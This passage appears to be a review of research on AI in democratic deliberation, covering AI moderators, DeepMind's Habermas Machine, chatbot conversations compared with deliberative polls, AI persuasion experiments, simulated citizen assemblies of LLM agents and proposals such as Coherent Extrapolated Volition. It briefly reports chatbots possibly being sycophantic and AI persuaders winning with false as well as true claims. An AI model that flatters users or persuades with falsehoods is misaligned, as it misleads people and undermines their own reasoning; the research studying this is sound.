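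AI does less here than the term "AI moderator" suggests. Gelauff and colleagues use it to transcribe speech, flag possibly abusive remarks for a human supervisor, and track which arguments from the agenda a group has neglected. The software then sometimes prompts a quiet participant about one of those arguments. It doesn't summarize the discussion, correct false claims or push for agreement. The guidelines for Stanford's human moderators also forbid most of this.

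In the Finnish trial, opinions shifted similarly with human and automated moderation. This is less surprising than it sounds, because both the person and the program mostly kept time. The trial could also have missed a real difference. The platform hosted 266 people for the trial. If the other groups were about as large and answers had a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, chance alone could produce a difference of about 0.04 between two groups. That is nearly half as far as the average small group moved in the 21 polls Luskin and colleagues analysed.

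The software comes closest to affecting what people think when it prompts them about neglected arguments. It withholds some prompts at random so the developers can measure whether prompting gets people to talk. Researchers could use the same randomization to test whether raising a neglected argument changes a group's opinion.

Meeting online also removes the coffee breaks and shared meals. Gelauff and colleagues say they have not managed to reproduce the camaraderie these create. Losing it may affect feelings toward the other party more than views about policy.

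### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system with much more influence over content. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) calls it the Habermas Machine, after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Participants, usually in groups of five, never talk to one another. Each spends five minutes writing a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The procedure then has five steps.

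1. A language model drafts many possible group statements from the opinions.
2. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, using that person's written opinion.
3. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose which drafts the participants see.
4. The participants rank these drafts themselves, and each writes a private critique of the winner.
5. The system drafts revised statements using the critiques. The participants rank those too, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

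Steps 2 and 3 are a simulated election. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) credit this election more than any other part of the system for the high levels of endorsement. Its voting rule determines how much a lone dissenter's view counts. For example, suppose the model predicts the following support for two drafts, on a scale from 0 to 10:

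| | Each of four members | Fifth member | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A | 9 | 1 | 7.4 |
| Draft B | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |

Draft A wins under an averaging rule, and also under a ranking rule, since four of the five members prefer it. Draft B wins under a rule that considers only the least satisfied member. The Habermas Machine uses rankings, and an earlier version of the system tried both of the other kinds of rule. Each rule has defenders, but someone has to choose one before the participants start writing.

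To compare the machine with people, the researchers asked one member of each of 75 groups to write competing statements, with a bonus for winning. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. The contest had no critique round, so it doesn't show how well the human mediators would have handled criticism. According to the article's summary, outside judges also rated the machine's statements as fairer, but the detailed results show no significant difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly.

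### Did the groups come to agree?

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question. A group of five split three to two scores 20 points, and one split four to one scores 60, so one person joining the majority adds 40 points. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average in three separate samples, which is about the rise we would see if one person joined the majority in every fifth group. In one sample, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

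The best evidence that the mediator's statements mattered comes from 372 people who read and rated one another's opinions, including opposing ones, but received no statements from a mediator. Their agreement didn't change. The mediator may not need to be an AI, though, because an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in the rounds that a human mediator won.

Participants' reports about their own views are harder to interpret. In 60 per cent of rounds they reported no change of view, and in 30 per cent they said they had moved closer to the group. Yet in two thirds of rounds they chose the final group statement over their own original paragraph as the better expression of their current view. The statement may have expressed their view better than they had, or it may have been broad enough for almost anyone to accept.

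Convergence mostly favoured the majority. The majority side grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds and the minority side in 20 to 26 per cent. This happened even though the revised statements gave minority opinions a weight of about 36 per cent, more than the minorities' average 29 per cent share of a group. Giving minority opinions extra weight therefore doesn't stop a majority from growing, though that growth is welcome if the majority is right.

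The researchers also ran a virtual assembly with 200 people who matched the British population on age, ethnicity and other characteristics. All the groups discussed the same nine questions over three weekly sessions, and opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of them.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
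| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for the first two and marginal for the rest. Opinion on Brexit did not change. The prison result is in the same direction as the Manchester poll's, although the virtual assembly, unlike the Manchester poll, had no experts.

A slanted AI could also have produced these shifts. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved further toward a position when more of their statements leaned that way, and found no significant link (p = 0.15). This is somewhat reassuring, but the check relies on differences between groups, so it would miss a slant if all the statements on a question leaned equally far in one direction.

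### Is agreement the right target?

Critics have objected more to the Habermas Machine's aim than to its statistics. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews several of their arguments. Volpe points out that Habermas did not think discussion should be steered toward consensus, and argues that a system optimized for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together for themselves. Palomo Hernández argues that the training data, the target and the voting rule each contain a view of what deliberation is for. The example of the two drafts supports her claim about the voting rule.

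Tessler and colleagues reply that people can endorse a group statement without sharing one opinion, because it fairly describes a "settled disagreement". Similarly, opponents of assisted dying at the French convention on the end of life voted for a report that set out their objections. This explains why people endorsed the statements, but not why the participants' own positions also converged.

Participants learn little from the process, which is a more serious problem, at least for anyone who wants to know where reflection leads. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the machine looks for common ground among people who are supposed to be informed already, and does nothing to inform them. Tessler and colleagues accept that ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. Five people who share a mistake about what prison costs can agree on a well-written paragraph without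 getting any closer to the attitudes they would hold after full consideration.

People may also not want to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes another study, in which people, especially those already sceptical of AI, were less willing to join a deliberation if an AI would facilitate it. Participants saw no AI output, so experience might change their minds. *Computation and Deliberation*, a post on the *Communications of the ACM* website, accepts the machine's results but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation. A procedure in which nobody meets does little for those relationships.

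No independent team appears to have published a replication. The developers' 2026 paper mainly discusses the original results and what would have to improve before public bodies could use such a system.

### Talking only to a chatbot

Far more people discuss politics with a general-purpose chatbot than will ever take part in a minipublic. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) tested whether these conversations move opinion in the same direction as a deliberative poll. They took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, and recruited 4,088 Americans online to discuss them with one of six LLMs released in 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.

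Each participant rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, chatted, and rated the proposals again. Three quarters discussed the topic with chatbots, and the rest, the control group, talked to the same chatbots about travel. The researchers gave the chatbots one instruction, to keep their model name secret, and invited participants to use the chatbots to explore their own views. The conversations lasted about ten minutes, and participants sent 6.6 messages on average.

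For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average shift after these chats with the average shift in the original poll. The two were positively related, both for proposals on American politics (p = 0.02) and for those on how chatbots should behave (p = 0.01). The control group showed no such relationship, so neither using a chatbot nor answering twice explains it. The p-values don't measure how closely a chat reproduces a poll.

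The result is still striking for a ten-minute chat. One possible reason is that the chatbots and the polls drew on the same arguments. The models may even have been trained on the published briefing materials and results. The choice of topics also matters. More than half of the proposals (36 by the published list) were about chatbots, and the researchers left out immigration, where opinion had moved furthest in Dallas, because the relevant facts had changed.

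The chats and the polls had different effects on disagreement.

| | After deliberative polls | After chats with an LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of views on American politics | −0.13 | +0.11 |
| Spread of views on chatbots | −0.13 | +0.10 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | −0.31 | +0.03 |

Spread here is the standard deviation on the scale from 0 to 10. It can shrink after one process and grow after another, even when the average changes by the same amount. If three people start at 3, 5 and 7, they might end at 5, 6 and 7 after a poll and at 3, 6 and 9 after separate chats. The average rises from 5 to 6 either way.

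The rise in spread is not firmly established, because it was statistically significant on its own but its difference from the control group was not (p = 0.07). The comparison of party gaps was not in the original analysis plan, and the change of +0.03 is indistinguishable from zero. The safer conclusion is that the chats did not bring people together as the polls had. Even that contrast may have other causes, since a ten-minute chat is much shorter than a poll and the participants were volunteers from an online panel.

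### Flattery or separate conversations?

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may have been sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. A Republican and a Democrat at the same table in Dallas had to listen to each other, while a chatbot could reinforce what each already thought. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test this.

The chatbots can't simply have echoed everyone, because the match with the polls held when the researchers looked separately at people with different starting views. But they could have moved people much as the polls did and also echoed them to some extent. Suppose a chatbot moves people roughly as a poll would, then pushes every supporter up by a further 0.2 and every opponent down by 0.2. This would move the camps apart, but within each camp the shifts would correlate with the poll's exactly as well as before, because adding the same amount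 to every number leaves a correlation unchanged.

The spread could also have grown without flattery. In a deliberative poll, everyone at a table gets the same briefing and hears the same discussion. A chatbot user who asks what wind power costs learns different things from one who asks how reliable it is, and the two may leave with different opinions even if every answer was accurate and balanced.

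To help separate these explanations, researchers could use transcripts to count the arguments each chatbot gave for and against the user's starting position. They could also tell a random half of the chatbots to present the strongest opposing case. If sycophancy caused the spread, the spread should shrink for that half, as long as the instruction also stopped the flattery.

Switching chatbots would probably not help much. Hewitt and colleagues found no clear differences in how the six models changed people's views, although users rated some models much more accurate and enjoyable than others. Each model discussed each topic with only about 43 people, so the study could have missed moderate differences. Still, if several chatbots all push people in the same direction, their agreement is weak confirmation of a view.

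### Reflecting with an AI before meeting other people

A chatbot can also prepare people for a discussion with each other. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three seven-minute activities. Some talked to an AI that asked about their reasons, their assumptions and how an opponent might think. Others answered similar questions alone in writing. The rest watched an unrelated video. Everyone then discussed a policy by text in a group of three. The policies were work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by the police, and an end to federal funding for public broadcasting.

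The researchers instructed the AI to stay neutral and not to supply facts. It had a much smaller role than the chatbots in DeliberationBench, and it had no visible effect on the direction in which opinion moved. Whichever activity they had done, participants on average became less favorable to facial recognition and the work requirements and did not shift on broadcasting. The changes below are on a seven-point scale.

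| Activity before the discussion | Individual change during the activity | Individual change overall | Change in the gap between a group's most extreme members during discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to the AI | 0.42 | 0.73 | −0.56 |
| Writing alone | 0.30 | 0.76 | −0.45 |
| Unrelated video | 0.24 | 0.79 | −0.37 |

People who talked to the AI did more of their rethinking before they met the others, but changed no more in total. This fits well with Goodin and Niemeyer's idea that much deliberation happens inside a person's head.

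The last column suggests that AI-guided reflection helped groups converge, but the evidence is weaker than the ordering makes it look. Li and colleagues report that the gap narrowed significantly in each condition, but they report no test of whether the narrowing differed between conditions. They also measured the narrowing from after the activity rather than from the start. If reflection had first moved some members apart, the discussion would have had a wider gap to close.

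They found a clearer benefit in the quality of the discussion. Groups that had talked to the AI scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups on an index of justified claims and respect for counterarguments. The same model guided the reflection and scored the messages, so its scores might have favoured a style it had encouraged. The researchers checked a sample of the scores against human judgments and compared the model with a second one, which reduces this concern.

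Even the groups that had watched a video converged without an AI's help, while people in the Habermas Machine study who only read one another's opinions did not. People seem to move closer when somebody responds to what they said, whether that is another participant or a mediator who revises a draft. A private chatbot also responds, but only to one person's side of the disagreement.

### Reasons or persuasive skill?

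An AI that changes someone's mind may have given her good reasons, or may just be persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), nearly 7,000 people held text conversations about British policies or a charity with an AI or a human trying to persuade them, without knowing which it was. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the policies and had time to research them.

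The debaters moved people 8.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with a neutral chat, and the AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. These systems had instructions to persuade, but the effects were smaller in DeliberationBench, where the chatbots had no such instructions.

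The AI seems to have won by writing more. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had practised against it disappeared. Across all human and AI conditions, the average number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect.

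Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, so although more claims could give people more reasons, as a deliberative poll tries to do, those reasons need not be true to persuade. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had made things up (r = 0.05), and false claims were as closely linked as true ones to people feeling they had learned a lot. So when participants call a discussion informative, as some in AmericaSpeaks did, that is weak evidence that they learned anything true.

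Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why the number of claims matters. Each claim may persuade people a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that persuades a particular listener. People may also take a long list as a sign that the case is strong, without responding to the reasons at all. An experiment could compare ten different arguments with one argument put in ten ways.

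How long a change lasts doesn't settle the matter either. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. The shifts in Dallas also faded within ten months, even though opponents had argued both sides there.

A better test would have equally capable AIs argue opposite sides to different people, chosen at random. In a simple model,

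shift when the AI argues for the policy = r + s

shift when the AI argues against it = r − s

where r is the push that comes from the arguments themselves, whoever presents them, and s is what a skilled persuader can add for either side. Suppose the first shift is +14 points and the second is −6. Then r is 4 and s is 10, so most of the first shift came from skill. Had the second shift been −14, r would be 0, and the fact that the AI had persuaded people would say nothing about the policy. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only one side of each policy, so their results can't be divided in this way.

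The model assumes that the AI is equally skilled on both sides, but the AI's training might prevent this. If listeners can't detect false claims, r includes the effect of convincing falsehoods, so someone would also have to check the facts.

Deliberative polls put opposing experts in front of the same audience so that their skills (s) roughly cancel. This makes the match between the chats and the polls in DeliberationBench more valuable as evidence. If the chatbots had moved people by skill alone, in whatever direction they happened to lean, there would be no particular reason to expect the same shifts that a balanced panel produced. The match is weaker evidence about a system told to win the argument, or about questions that no deliberative poll has covered, which include most questions about ultimate values.

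## Can AI systems deliberate in people's place?

In all of these experiments, people still reported their own views at the end. In *simulated deliberation*, researchers instead prompt or train LLMs to stand in for citizens, let them discuss a question, and treat the outcome as an estimate of what real citizens would conclude. If these estimates were good, researchers could get them in minutes for many questions that no deliberative poll has covered.

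*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) argues that the stand-ins in a simulated deliberation must start with the opinions of the people they represent, and that what others say in the discussion must shape how those opinions change.

### Learning from recorded minipublics

Jan Leike, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, made an early proposal in *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (2023). He notes that AI companies decide for everyone how a chatbot should discuss abortion or which jokes it should refuse to tell. A minipublic could decide instead, but each one costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a chatbot's developers face millions of such questions. His proposal has four steps.

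1. Collect questions about values, such as how a chatbot should answer a politically sensitive request.
2. Pay people of varied backgrounds to deliberate on these questions, with AI assistants to look up facts, and record what they say and decide. Each person also writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions behind their views.
3. Train a language model on the recordings, so that it imitates each participant when given that participant's page.
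4. For a new question, run copies of the model with different backgrounds, let them deliberate, and combine their conclusions through compromise or a vote.

A user who disliked a chatbot's answer could press a button to start a simulated minipublic, then read the debate or join in. Leike wanted people to keep making the important decisions themselves.

Leike also listed many weaknesses. The few people in the recordings would influence every later answer, and much would depend on the voting rule. Nobody would be accountable for a bad decision. Designers could make the simulated participants more willing to compromise than real people, but that would make them less faithful representatives. He also thought it was technically hard to simulate somebody who learns about a subject and changes her mind, which is the part of deliberation that matters most here.

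A harder problem is how to make simulated people better informed and more intelligent without changing their values, since education tends to change values too. The definition of the full-consideration attitude has the same problem. Leike proposed representing people's current values, waiting for real people to change their minds, and then recording their values again. Moral progress would then go no faster than it does among humans.

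Other projects use the language of deliberation for much simpler procedures. *Utility Engineering* (2025) describes a simulated "citizen assembly" that sets target preferences for an AI model. An LLM receives citizen profiles based on census data and votes as each citizen on which of two outcomes is better. The citizens don't discuss anything, so this is closer to a simulated opinion poll.

### Simulating two real polls

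Jang and colleagues tested simulated deliberation against a 2017 deliberative poll in South Korea on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. They built 498 *agents*, each a copy of an LLM prompted with a real respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents answered the survey, read short summaries of both sides' arguments, answered again, and then debated in groups of six for three rounds. The researchers repeated this with six models. The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming construction, among those who chose a side.

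| | First survey | After reading | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |
| Range across all six models | 28.7–89.0 | 34.0–63.3 | 30.6–49.1 |

All six simulations ended with a majority for halting construction, whereas the real panel favoured resuming it. The simulations missed the panel's final result by 10 to 29 points, while a forecast of no change from the first survey would have missed it by about 2.

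The models' training data apparently covered the poll, since all six correctly stated its outcome when asked directly. This knowledge doesn't seem to have affected the simulations much. When the researchers gave the plant a fictional name, no model came more than 2 points closer to the real panel, and three moved further away.

The simulated event was much more limited than the real one, which included three days of discussion, expert presentations and moderators. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning mode, so the models might do better with it on. But the limited discussion can't explain why most of the models differed so much from the panel before it began.

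In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) simulated participants in America in One Room, the 2019 event in Dallas, by giving five models the participants' characteristics, including party, income and education. They compared the models' answers before and after balanced briefing materials. Most of the tests included no discussion. The table shows the average change, on a scale from 0 to 10, on five questions about "those people" on the other side, such as whether they think clearly. A positive number means more hostility.

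| | Change in hostility |
|---|---|
| Human participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |

GPT-5.1 moved in the opposite direction from people, DeepSeek hardly moved, and the other three models moved five to seven times as far as people did. GPT-5.1 did better on policy, though it still moved the opposite way from people on 12 of 47 questions. Wali and Tayyab conclude that the models rely on stereotypes of partisans instead of working out how a person would respond to the material.

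As a check, they replaced the briefing with articles about pasta, gardening and chess. GPT-5.1 and Gemini each became less hostile by 0.75 points, more than three times the reduction among human participants after the weekend in Dallas. Any before-and-after change in an LLM's answers therefore needs comparing with the change after irrelevant text, just as human studies need a control group. Compared with the irrelevant articles, the political briefing made GPT-5.1 more hostile by 1.25 points and Gemini less hostile by 0.61. This makes Gemini's reduction about three times the human one, rather than more than six times.

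The comparison with people is also unequal, because the people had a weekend of discussion and the models had only the briefing. Adding a simulated discussion improved GPT-5.1's results, so that it moved the wrong way on one of the five questions instead of four, but it made Gemini's worse, increasing its change to 18 times the change in people.

Both studies also found too little variety. In a separate survey, Jang and colleagues compared 640 invented Korean personas with real respondents. Two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region gave the same first and second choices 46 to 47 per cent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for two real people. A simulated assembly of 500 may therefore contain far fewer points of view than its size suggests.

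Neither study tested Leike's proposal, because neither trained a model on recorded deliberation. Richer descriptions of people may not be enough on their own to make agents accurate. In the Korean survey, agents given only four demographic facts were off by 30 points on average, and agents also given a life story were off by 31. But those stories were invented, and Leike wanted each participant to write about what had really shaped their views.

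### Do the agents respond to one another?

Jang and colleagues also ran debates on Korean environmental and family policy, with three agents on each side. Between 35 and 50 per cent of the agents changed sides over three rounds. The researchers then ran the same agents as "sealed monologues", in which each agent could see only its own earlier statements. In five of the six models, the groups ended up in nearly the same place as in the debates, which suggests that persuasion between agents had little effect on the group outcome.

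So most of the movement didn't depend on anyone else's arguments. A one-line reminder of an agent's starting position sharply reduced the movement, whether or not the agent also argued for that position. In the nuclear poll, the researchers showed agents an argument against their current view and varied only its supposed source. Between 81 and 93 per cent switched sides when the argument was labelled as the agent's own previous turn. In every model, fewer switched when it was attributed to another participant than when it had no source.

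This does not show in the transcripts. Two other LLMs graded the debates for justification, respect and responsiveness, and groups in which no agent changed its mind scored at least as well on nearly every measure as groups in which many did. Deliberation researchers grade human discussions in similar ways, but a high grade for these debates is not evidence that the agents influenced one another.

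The starting positions mattered little too. On six of seven questions, groups that began unanimously on one side, unanimously on the other, or evenly split all finished close together. At AmericaSpeaks, by contrast, people's final views depended on who sat at their table. The simulated groups' convergence more likely reflects a default position in the model than the force of the best arguments. The groups finished on the side that most of the personas had chosen before any discussion, and on five of the seven questions the real public's view lay outside the range of the groups' endpoints. Jang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Amir Taubenfeld and colleagues in which simulated partisans also drifted toward the underlying model's stance.

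Standard models of group opinion can't produce some of these outcomes. In the simplest, each participant's new position is a weighted average of everyone's current positions:

new position = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

where the weights w are not negative and add up to 1. Three participants who start at 3, 5 and 6 can then never end at 8. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that groups from some model families do end outside the range in which they started. People can do this as well, if a new argument convinces them all. In the monologues, though, agents moved without hearing anyone else's arguments, which again suggests a pull toward a position that no participant had stated.

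Jang and colleagues think LLM debates may be more useful for finding arguments than for predicting opinion. During a debate, their agents nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave, and most gave reasons for both sides. Organizers could use a list of these reasons to check a briefing booklet for gaps. The researchers had no data on the arguments real citizens make, so they couldn't test whether the list was complete.

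### Groups of models on moral questions

In other research, models give their own moral judgments instead of playing citizens. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian and colleagues tested six models on dilemmas like the runaway trolley. Working alone, each model first rated how acceptable the harmful action was on a scale from 1 to 7. Two or three copies of the same model then discussed the dilemma for six rounds and tried to agree.

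Groups of models were more accepting of harm than single models in "personal" dilemmas, where the agent has to hurt somebody directly. The odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times those for a model on its own. Ratings did not change significantly in "impersonal" dilemmas, such as dilemmas that involve flipping a switch. All six models shifted in the same direction, though GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three.

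This resembles the shift in human groups' verdicts, but the causes seem to differ. Keshmirian and colleagues cite research in which human groups became more sensitive to consequences, whereas five of the six LLMs became more willing to endorse harming some people to help others. Some LLM groups may also have become more impartial between strangers and friends, but the evidence conflicts. The article reports an overall increase in impartiality, but its estimates for five of the six models are negative. Groups of Llama 3.3 became more favourable to some choices with the worst overall outcomes, which no utilitarian would recommend.

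Copies of one model, such as GPT-4.1, also have no separate information to share, whereas people in a group can learn arguments they had never heard. The shift may instead have come from the longer text or the instruction to agree. A single model reasoning alone for six rounds would be a better comparison than one that only gives its own rating, and the sealed monologues suggest that it might shift just as far.

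Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had pairs of different models debate everyday conflicts. They took 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The posts were those on which commenters disagreed most, and all were recent enough that the models had probably not seen them in training. Each model gave one of five verdicts, such as that the poster was to blame or that nobody was, and each pair had up to four rounds to agree.

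When both models answered at the same time, they agreed immediately on between half and two thirds of the posts. On the rest, the outcome depended heavily on which models were debating.

| Pair | Changed its first verdict | Changed its first verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | Claude: 28.2% | GPT-4.1: 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 | Gemini: 41.2% | GPT-4.1: 0.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude: 34.1% | Gemini: 33.3% |

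Claude and GPT-4.1 first disagreed and then agreed on 24.5 per cent of posts. Since GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on at most 3.1 per cent of posts, at least 87 per cent of those agreements were on its first answer. When GPT-4.1 was paired with Gemini, the figure was at least 98 per cent. GPT-4.1 also cleared the poster of blame in about 80 per cent of cases, far more often than the other models, so reaching consensus mostly meant adopting the more lenient model's view.

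GPT-4.1 was not stubborn in every format. When the models answered in turn, so that later speakers saw the earlier verdicts, GPT-4.1 and Gemini conformed much more than Claude, and the speaking order strongly affected their answers. Sachdeva and van Nuenen describe this with a model that gives each possible verdict a score:

score = model's general preference + effect of the dilemma + inertia + conformity × number of earlier votes

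Inertia counts only for the verdict the model gave in the previous round. A higher score makes a verdict more likely. If conformity were 0.7, each earlier vote for a verdict would roughly double its odds, since e^0.7 is about 2. The same model could then reach a different moral conclusion in the third seat than in the first, given the same facts.

Models that reached agreement also came to cite more of the same values, such as personal autonomy or honest communication. The overlap grew by 30 to 60 per cent in debates that ended in agreement, and by 6 to 17 per cent in those that didn't. Shared values may have led the models to the same verdict, or a model that switched sides may have copied the other's justification, much as Ben might adjust his stated values to suit his policy.

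### Shared training, speaking order and stakes

Human groups can also converge for bad reasons, but shared training is a special problem for groups of LLMs. If every pair of agents has errors with the same correlation ρ, then n agents carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 500 agents and a correlation of 0.3, that is only about 3.3. Adding more copies hardly helps. Different model families might help more, but their training data overlap too, and if one of them refuses to move, the group may simply adopt its answer.

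The effect of speaking order has a closer human parallel, since people also go along with earlier speakers. Organizers of human deliberations reduce this by collecting final answers privately. Asking an LLM privately doesn't remove the influence if the earlier verdicts are still in the model's input. Researchers can at least rerun a debate in every order and discard conclusions that change with the order.

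Agents also have nothing at stake. The Texans who discussed wind power would pay their utility's bills, and the Irish assembly's members would live under the law they recommended. None of these experiments shows how much having a stake affects the result, but it matters to legitimacy regardless. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues that LLMs cannot serve some democratic functions even in principle, and Leike considered it a major drawback that people would not really take part.

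### What a valid simulation would have to show

A convincing test would use a deliberative poll held after the models' training data ended. Researchers would give the models the briefing booklet and the participants' first answers, block internet access, and publish the predictions before the event. At least some topics should be new to deliberative polling. Opinion in the Texas polls moved the same way from city to city, so a model that had learned the results of earlier polls could predict the direction of opinion change without simulating the deliberation.

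One way to score the predictions is

skill = 1 − Σ(predicted shift − actual shift)² / Σ(actual shift)²

where Σ adds up the results for all the questions. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting no change on any question scores 0. A simulation that got every direction right but made every shift six times too large would score −24, far worse than no prediction at all. Wali and Tayyab suggest correcting such exaggeration with a small real poll on the same subject. That could work if the exaggeration is consistent, but it means running a real poll for each new subject, which gives up some of the savings.

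Even a good score wouldn't show that the simulated discussion had contributed anything. The simulation should also predict better than sealed monologues and a statistical forecast from ordinary survey data, and it should reproduce the spread of opinion and the gap between parties as well as the averages. Because participants are randomly assigned to small groups, researchers could run a sharper test by simulating each real group with its actual members and checking whether the model predicts which groups moved furthest. A model that doesn't account for what participants tell one another should fail this test, unless the members' own characteristics are enough to predict the differences.

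Success on policy questions might not carry over to values. According to *Artificial Utopia* (2025), whether LLMs can represent the shift in values that a citizens' assembly might cause is an unsolved problem, because LLMs learn from the writing of particular present-day cultures. Researchers would need real examples of such shifts to test a simulation against, and deliberative polls have so far provided hardly any.

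## What does the evidence imply for idealized reflection run by AI?

Proposals for idealized reflection concern what people would come to value after far more learning and thought than the weekend of a deliberative poll allows, and some would have a powerful AI act on the answer. Deliberative polls are among the few measurements of what happens when ordinary people get better conditions for thinking, but their results may not show how that longer process would begin.

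### What the proposals ask for

An early and influential proposal is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It begins with a man called Fred who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky uses the term *volition* for what Fred would choose if he knew better.

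He proposed that a superintelligent AI should estimate what humankind as a whole would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The AI would then act where these extrapolated wishes agree. Agreement here is not a majority vote, since a strong, settled wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent.

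Yudkowsky expected some extrapolations to fail. A person's future wishes may be unpredictable, which he calls *spread*, or contradict one another, which he calls *muddle*. If there is too much of either, the AI should leave the question open or shut down instead of guessing. Extrapolations also vary in what he calls *distance*. At a short distance, the person would readily agree with the conclusion once somebody explained it. At a medium distance, they would need a long education first, and at a long distance, they would find it incomprehensible.

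The procedure is only a starting point, because people's extrapolated wishes might include replacing it. *What I Think, If Not Why*, a later restatement by Yudkowsky, describes overlaying the possible reflective equilibria of the whole species and writing whatever new code has the most coherent support among them. A *reflective equilibrium* is a state in which a person's general principles and judgments about particular cases no longer conflict.

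The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have discussed a slower process, the *long reflection*, in which people do the reflecting themselves. Humanity would first make itself safe from extinction, then take a long time to work out what to aim for before doing anything irreversible.

Both ideas are more attractive if different people would reach similar conclusions. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that people probably would not. They expect advanced AI to let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each covering millions of years of thought. Even so, they think people who start with different values and prefer different ways of reflecting could reach very different conclusions without anyone making a factual or logical mistake.

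### Is there one answer to find?

Philosophers who base a person's good on her desires rarely use the desires she happens to have, because she may lack relevant information. In an example from Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. A common solution is to use the desires she would have if she were fully informed.

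David Sobel had already argued, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), that this solution is unworkable. One of his objections is that we are able to value things as we do partly because of the limitations that full information removes. Suppose a woman is choosing between life in a closed convent and a career as a war correspondent. To be fully informed, she would have to know what each life is like from the inside. But part of what a nun values may depend on never having seen a war, so someone who knew both lives vividly could no longer value the convent as a nun does.

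In 1995, Connie Rosati similarly questioned whether anyone can evaluate possible lives except from the standpoint of one of them. Peter Railton's version of the theory is based on what the informed woman would want her present, uninformed self to want. This does separate the adviser from the person being advised, but the adviser still has to compare the convent with the war zone.

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain. This version wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines that perform a computation it cannot explain to the ordinary Carlsmith, who would rather have happy puppies. Carlsmith stipulates that he would agree if he went through the same process, but he would also come to agree with a brainwasher if he were brainwashed. He therefore needs a standard for telling reflection from brainwashing.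 If reflection determines his values, that standard can't come from facts about his values that are independent of reflection.

The order of events might matter too. Someone who reads a persuasive novel about selfishness at the beginning of his reflection may end up with different values from someone who reads it at the end, even if both read the same books.

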